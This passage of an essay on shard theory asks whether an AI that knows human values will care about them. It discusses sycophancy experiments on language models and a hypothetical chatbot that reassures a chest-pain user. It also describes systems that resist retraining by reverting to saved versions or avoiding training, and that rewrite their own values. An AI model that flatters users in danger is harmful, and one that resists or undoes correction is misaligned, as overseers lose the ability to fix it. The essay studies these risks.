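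He got a similar result by training two smaller models to prefer answers that don't give in. Agreement fell from 28 to 2 percent in one and from 52 to 28 percent in the other, but a probe trained on sycophancy still detected false statements about as well as before. Some of the overlap between heads was already present in a small Qwen model that had only been pretrained.

Pandey says that such training masks the sycophancy circuit without removing it, and warns that anyone with access to the weights could bring the behaviour back by silencing the heads. That risk is real, but the larger effect in the newer Llama also suggests, more hopefully, that training gave an existing signal more control over the answer. In shard theory's terms, the model had already learned the concept by predicting text, and later training strengthened the concept's link to what the model says. The comparison covers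 only one pair of models at that size, and Meta changed many things between them, so we can't tell which part of the training was responsible.

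## Whether the gap between knowing and caring returns

In the sycophancy experiments, a model's internal signal that a user was wrong often had some effect on the answer, and later training could give it more. Bensinger's genie has nothing like this for training to strengthen, because what the wisher wants has no pull on its choices. The gap that shard theory predicts differs from this classical one on four points:

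| | Classical gap | Shard version |
|---|---|---|
| Where it lies | Between what the agent knows and a separate goal | Between two concepts in one network, whose links to action differ in strength |
| Whether it is all-or-nothing | Usually, since the goal either includes people's welfare or leaves it out | No, since a link can have any strength |
| Whether it varies with context | No, the same goal scores every outcome | Yes, a concept has influence only where it is active |
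| Whether training can close it | Only by replacing the goal, since more knowledge doesn't help | Often, if training includes cases where the two concepts come apart |

The contrast isn't perfectly sharp, because a classical agent can also care a little if its utility function has a small term for welfare beside a large one for approval. In *Shard Theory*, Udell describes shards as what a utility function looks like in an agent with a limited brain. A ranking of all possible worlds is far too big to store, so the brain stores only a few terms, each tied to something it can recognise. He thinks that if the shards ever negotiated perfectly, the agent would resemble one maximising a single blended utility function.

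The shard version looks most hopeful on the last point. Fixing the genie would mean replacing its goal, which a capable genie would try to prevent. Trainers who find two concepts in one network can shift influence from one to the other, as Kirichenko and colleagues did when they made an image classifier rely less on backgrounds and more on birds. This assumes the system doesn't resist, but it might once it understands its own training.

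### A wedding toast and a chest pain

Suppose a chatbot can either reassure a user or say something unwelcome. Its concept of approval favours reassurance, and its concept of benefit favours the unwelcome truth. Let the two links have the strengths that the simple unit reached after training only on welcome help, 2.36 for approval and 1.18 for benefit. The chance that it reassures the user is then

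sigmoid(2.36 × activity of approval − 1.18 × activity of benefit)

One user shows it a dull wedding toast and hopes to hear that it's funny. Another has chest pain and hopes to hear that it's indigestion. The activities below are invented, but they show what the outcome depends on:

| Situation | Approval | Benefit | Chance of reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull toast | 1 | 0.2 | 89% |
| Chest pain, if benefit can't go above 1 | 1 | 1 | 76% |
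| Chest pain, if benefit grows with the danger | 1 | 3 | 24% |
| The same, but the user is begging for reassurance | 2 | 3 | 76% |

Flattering someone about a dull toast does little harm, and many people would do the same for a friend. In the chest pain case, the weaker motive prevails only if the danger makes the concept of benefit much more active without doing the same for approval. A utility function with even a small term for harm could weight a likely death thousands of times more heavily than a dull toast. But the update rule doesn't make a concept's activity grow in proportion to the stakes, so a motive adequate for toasts may be far too weak for emergencies.

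People show a similar gap. A defender of the theory, commenting on *Shard Theory*, cites the experiments in which ordinary people obeyed cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat. The commenter argues that the situation strongly activated shards for deference, which had grown in similar situations, and adds that the theory would not predict unusual deference around chihuahuas. Presumably most of these people cared about others' pain in the rest of their lives, but that concern had too little influence to stop them from obeying.

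### How much of the gap comes back

Shard theory doesn't rule out the gap in its classical form. When the rater in the earlier example followed approval, the link from benefit ended up at about 0.001, so even an activity of 3 would change the score by only 0.003. This chatbot could explain the symptoms of a heart attack perfectly well, but it would tell a user with those symptoms that they had indigestion about as readily as if it had no concept of benefit. The gap would return in full only if rewards went against benefit quite consistently or the concept of benefit were inactive throughout training. Neither seems likely for a chatbot whose raters sometimes reward unwelcome truths, but a system trained on a narrow task might never be rewarded while its concept of anyone's welfare is active.

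In shard theory, a system's motives refer to the same concepts it uses to understand the world. This removes Bensinger's difficulty that programmers must write the goal first, so a system that understands human values could come to care about them. But the gap can return, because a network can use a concept for prediction without that concept influencing what it chooses.

The theory's definition of a value offers another way to deny the gap. If values are contextual influences on decisions, as in CHAI's summary, then any influence counts. The chatbot that reassures the chest pain patient 76 percent of the time values the patient's welfare, because it would do so 91 percent of the time if the patient's welfare had no influence. By this standard, the chatbot both knows what is good for people and cares about it.

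That seems too easy, and defenders of the theory admit that the definition has a drawback. One of them, again commenting on *Shard Theory*, describes testing positive for COVID and then having to isolate alone, which made the commenter less inclined to take another test. By the theory's definition, this reluctance is a value against COVID tests, but the commenter prefers to call it an "anti-COVID-test subshard." In the same discussion, Steven Byrnes would use "desires" for what the theory calls values.

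A person can also be moved by something without valuing it. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's *Reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values* (2024) imagines a sadist who feels good whenever he hurts someone, but doesn't endorse hurting people and avoids it. He is strongly drawn to cruelty, but most people wouldn't say that he values it. In ordinary use, valuing something partly means siding with it against competing motives.

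Calling the chatbot's weak concern a value doesn't settle whether anyone should rely on it. A user needs to know how strong the concern is, where it operates and whether it outweighs approval when the two conflict. Judged by these questions, the gap between knowing and caring usually returns in a weaker form, where what the system knows moves it, but not enough. A weaker gap isn't always less harmful, since Marklund and colleagues' agent was strongly motivated to reach the end goal but never went there.

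### Wanting the donut less

If reward has left a motive too weak, perhaps the system's own knowledge could strengthen it. Udell describes a related puzzle that shard theory doesn't explain well. People sometimes seem to strengthen or weaken their values just by thinking, with no reward to cause the change. The theory can explain why a shard steers away from heroin, which would strengthen its rivals, but it has trouble explaining how a shard could shrink through reflection alone. Udell wondered whether to deny that people can change their values this way, and left the question open.

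*Shard theory: is it true for humans?* (2024), which compares the theory with psychology and neuroscience, argues that shard theory leaves out this kind of influence from above. A person who has learned to like juice may reach for a juice box, then remember that it belongs to a coworker and stop. The post also points out that most of the ideas behind people's long-term plans come from what others have told them or shown them by example, rather than from their own rewards. But it calls conscious thought "an occasional interference" in motives that conditioning has mostly formed, because if conscious thought were usually in charge, nobody would need to diet and addiction would be rare.

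The philosopher Peter Carruthers collects stronger evidence in *A Domain-General Adaptation for Tribal Value-Acquisition* that beliefs can change motives directly. People who believe a wine is expensive enjoy it more, and activity in the brain's reward circuitry changes too, so the effect isn't limited to what they report. A single short story about an unfamiliar group of people can create an attitude towards them that survives many rounds of conditioning in the opposite direction. In one study he cites, children who heard that "Squarefaces are good, Thinfaces are bad" formed matching attitudes, but repeatedly pairing the groups with pleasant or unpleasant things didn't have this effect.

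Carruthers thinks the same mechanism lets children take on the norms of their society. When they learn that an act is forbidden, that belief makes the act seem bad before anyone has punished them for it. They come to value following the norm for its own sake. People who complied only for strategic reasons would slip up more often, and others would notice that they were insincere.

The genie never takes this step from knowing what others value to valuing it, and a system could predict well without taking it either. Carruthers assumes that the mechanism is innate and apparently unique to humans. He explains it as an adaptation to life in tribes, where people who didn't share the group's tastes and norms risked ridicule and exile. If he is right, the human case should reassure Pope and Turner less, because people may come to care about what others value partly through an inherited mechanism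 that nobody has tried to build into a language model.

One commenter who broadly agrees with shard theory thinks that people acquire values largely through language. On this view, societies construct values over a long time, and people absorb them mostly as associations between words, through something like the text prediction that trains a language model. Inborn drives then ground these associations. The commenter suggests that developers use a model's verbal knowledge of morality to evaluate possible actions, and use the evaluations as reward. The commenter sees an advantage in this because what people say about values is closer to their ideals than their behaviour is. But the proposal relies on new reward to turn knowledge into motives. It also rewards the system for whatever its verbal judge rates highly, which brings back the problem of telling a helpful answer from one that just gets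 a high rating.

### Reward as evidence

A more radical proposal comes from the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*. He starts from a common learning rule in which an agent estimates the value V of each situation, meaning how much reward it can expect from there on. When it moves from situation s to situation s′ and receives reward r, it corrects its estimate for s by

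δ = (r + V(s′)) − V(s)

If a mouse hears a sound and then unexpectedly gets cheese worth 1, its prediction error is 1, and it learns that the sound predicts something good. In the textbook version, the agent both learns from the reward, r, and tries to get it. In De Font-Reaulx's version, the agent is trying to get a hidden quantity he calls basic value, and r is only evidence about that quantity, just as light on the retina is evidence about how far away an object is.

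If reward is only evidence of what something is worth, other evidence can change desires too. In de Font-Reaulx's example, someone wants a donut, reads that it has 600 calories, and wants it less. Without eating it or feeling ill afterwards, they inferred that it was worth less than they had thought, and the inference changed the wanting itself. Shard theory can instead explain this as the calorie count activating a health shard, which outweighed an unchanged donut shard. One could test the two accounts by checking whether the craving returns at full strength when the person isn't thinking about health. Carruthers' wine results slightly favour de Font-Reaulx's account, because the belief changed the enjoyment and didn't merely add a competing motive.

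This sounds promising for a chatbot. If a model treated ratings as evidence of what benefits people, it could learn that raters overrate flattery, and discount their ratings accordingly. De Font-Reaulx compares a manufactured reward to an optical illusion, which people can allow for once they know what causes it. In a forum comment posted as paul dfr, he adds that an agent unsure of its reward signal's accuracy would have reason to avoid irreversible actions, since it might later find that it had been wrong about what was valuable. This caution would be useful in the high-stakes cases where a weak concern for welfare is least reliable.

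Without such discounting, the method depends on the errors averaging out. Suppose an honest answer is worth 0.8 and raters score it 0.6 half the time and 1.0 the other half. If the learner corrects its estimate by a small fraction of the error each time, the estimate will settle around 0.8. But if the raters always give 0.9 to a flattering answer that is worth 0.2, the estimate will settle at 0.9, and more such ratings won't correct it. De Font-Reaulx acknowledges this limit, using the example of an agent whose basic value is healthy eating and whose signal is sugar.

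The policy gradients described earlier also pose a practical obstacle, because they give a model no way to discount a bad rating. Even if a chatbot confidently classified a user's reward for flattery as a mistake, the reward would still strengthen the flattery.

### The motive behind the revision

A defender of shard theory made the most direct reply to all this. Suppose someone has learned to check every plan for spiders but doesn't mind them. They will notice that a plan involves spiders and go on planning. The fact changes their plan only if they already have a motive that makes it matter. In the same way, learning that a donut has 600 calories puts people off it only if they already care about their weight or health, and someone who hadn't eaten for two days might want it more.

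In the chest pain example, if the user mentions that the pain has spread to their left arm, the activity of the chatbot's concept of benefit might rise from 1 to 3. The chance of reassurance would then fall from 76 to 24 percent, even without a new reward or a change to any link. But if the link from benefit were zero, multiplying it by any activity would still give zero. The chatbot would know more about the heart attack but be no less likely to reassure the user.

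Human norm learning doesn't quite fit this reply. A child can come to feel that an act is bad because everyone says so, even without a prior motive to be good, because the child is disposed to come to value what they believe is valuable. A learner therefore needs either a relevant motive or a disposition like this one, and shard theory doesn't explain where an AI would get the disposition. Pretraining might supply a rough substitute. Tice and colleagues' models made good choices more often after simply being trained on text about well-behaved AIs, though they may have been predicting what an AI would do in that kind of text.

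De Font-Reaulx's account has the same limit. He defines basic value as whatever quantity regulates motivation, and he doesn't claim that anything in the world corresponds to it. He imagines a man, Kurt, who optimises for holiness. The theory can fully explain Kurt's psychology even if nothing is holy. Similarly, an AI might reason flawlessly about its basic value, correct every motive that misrepresented it, and end up with a precise understanding of something that has nothing to do with people.

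### Protecting the wrong value

So far the system's motives have changed only when something acted on them from outside. In Turner's diamond story, the robot eventually begins to manage its own motives. It is still learning by prediction, and it can't predict its own future without understanding its shards. Turner compares it to a person who wants pretzels only when a bag is nearby. Unless they know this about themselves, they'll wrongly expect to walk past the bag and out of the door.

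Once the robot can foresee how training will alter it, it rejects plans that would make it care less about diamonds. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* suggests that it could protect itself by testing an update on an isolated copy first, returning to a saved version if its values had drifted, or limiting how strongly any one shard can activate. It needs such limits because a new situation might activate its power-seeking shard unusually strongly, and that shard could quickly rewrite the others, which Turner calls an "internal coup."

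None of these precautions depends on the system valuing diamonds. A system that valued approval would foresee that a round of training on unwelcome truths would make it care less about approval, so it would avoid that training or undo the result. Its knowledge of human values would help, because it could predict which feedback would move it towards those values. Udell describes someone who protects their values by turning down a prestigious law school, because the life it leads to would feed an egoistic streak they dislike. An ambitious person could likewise turn down a year of volunteer work for fear of losing their drive.

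When a system has a single settled goal, its stability is also evidence only that the goal has stopped changing, not that it is the right goal. *In defense of wrapper minds* argues that training tends to produce such systems, because a system that already pursues what training rewards needs little further correction. A commenter replied that a smart system could also need few corrections if it cared about something that merely correlated with the rewarded goal, or if it broke out of training altogether.

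If the system protects approval in this way, more training alone can no longer close the gap. The link from benefit might still be well above zero, but developers could no longer strengthen it without the system's cooperation, which would make the shard version like the classical one in this respect.

### A share for the good motives

Udell hopes that people would get something even from an imperfect mixture of shards. If training produces some shards for human values among many alien ones, he expects the human-value shards to act as "our representatives on the inside." Once the shards are smart enough to bargain, the human-value shards would secure part of the outcome for what people care about, and even a small part of the reachable universe would be a great deal.

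Turner's story includes such a bargain, which he calls a "values handshake." The robot has one subshard for acquiring diamonds and another for looking at them. Sometimes it stops to admire a nearby diamond and misses a brief chance to acquire a hundred others. If it collected the hundred first and admired the diamond afterwards, both subshards would get more of what they favour. The robot therefore rewrites itself to stop wasting such opportunities and ends up with a single stable utility function.

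Both subshards gain in this example because their goals are compatible. A welfare shard would be in a weaker position, especially if it operates only in certain contexts. In Turner's account, the handshake takes place among the shards active at the time. A welfare shard that responds to users in distress may be inactive while the system redesigns itself, and it would then have no influence on the terms.

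Even a shard that takes part may have little influence outside the situations where it usually operates. Udell thinks the shards would look for a common policy that satisfies each of them in its own situations, much as philosophers test moral theories against their intuitions about particular cases. This leaves open what the policy does elsewhere. A welfare shard formed in conversations about health could secure honest medical advice but have no effect on a plan to reorganise a country's food supply. Udell also says that capable shards would work around simple ones that conflicted with them. If the welfare shard had remained a reflex while the approval shard had learned to plan, welfare's hoped-for share could be very small.

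The shards that care about human values could also end up with no influence. Byrnes objected that a system able to change itself might erase some of its desires, including those about human flourishing, just as people try to rid themselves of a taste for junk food or a streak of cruelty. Another commenter said that, given the choice, they would probably keep a few large goals, such as having a positive impact, and drop the desire to eat good food. When asked what would stop the other shards from extinguishing the human ones, Udell answered that only the human shards' own success in defending themselves would. He pointed out that most people have a complex balance of values rather than a single value that has eliminated the others. That is some evidence that the human shards could survive, but people have very little power to edit themselves, and Udell accepts that what they would do with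 more is an open question.

Developers could try to give a system a preference for keeping all its values. Byrnes thinks this is worth studying but harder than training an ordinary motive. Trainers can guess what a robot is thinking about when it is looking at a diamond, and time the reward accordingly. But they would need powerful tools for reading its internal activity to know which thought they were rewarding when it is considering its own desires.

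### When values become explicit

One critic thinks bargaining describes only a young system. A shard is a habit formed in particular situations, but a system that reflects can study its habits, work out what they seem to be for, and adopt that as a goal. For example, someone whose aversion to spiders responds only to familiar cues might accept a bet to sleep in a haunted house because spiders never come to mind, but if they had concluded "I want to avoid spiders", they would think to ask whether the house has any. The critic expects a superintelligent system to do this with all its shards, combine the resulting goals into one utility function, and optimise it as hard as it can.

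The final goal could be very different from the habits it came from. The critic's example is a kind person who starts with habits of not killing, cheering people up and being a good friend, summarises them as utilitarianism, and then does something terrible for the greater good. In the same way, an AI might decide that its concern for people was always a crude version of a more abstract purpose that doesn't require any people.

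A defender replied that such conversions are rare even among people who take philosophy seriously. Most people who adopt an ideology, the defender said, still make nearly all their decisions from their old situational habits and would be alarmed at the prospect of losing them. The defender also denied that a separate planner could take over from the shards, since existing shards make any decision to adopt an explicit goal. The critic answered that people who keep their old habits aren't acting on their conclusions, and that a superintelligence would. The defender seems right about where the decision comes from, but existing motives could still favour adopting a goal that later displaces them, as with the commenter who would give up good food.

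To make its values explicit, a chatbot would have to interpret its own record. If it had mostly given help that people welcomed, that record would fit "I help people" and "I please people" equally well, the same ambiguity its trainers left in the rewards. The chatbot might choose the description its strongest motives favour, which would be "I please people" given the links in the chest pain example. Or it might rely on what it has read about the purpose of an assistant and conclude that it was meant to help. Even then, some existing motive would have to make it care what it was meant to do.
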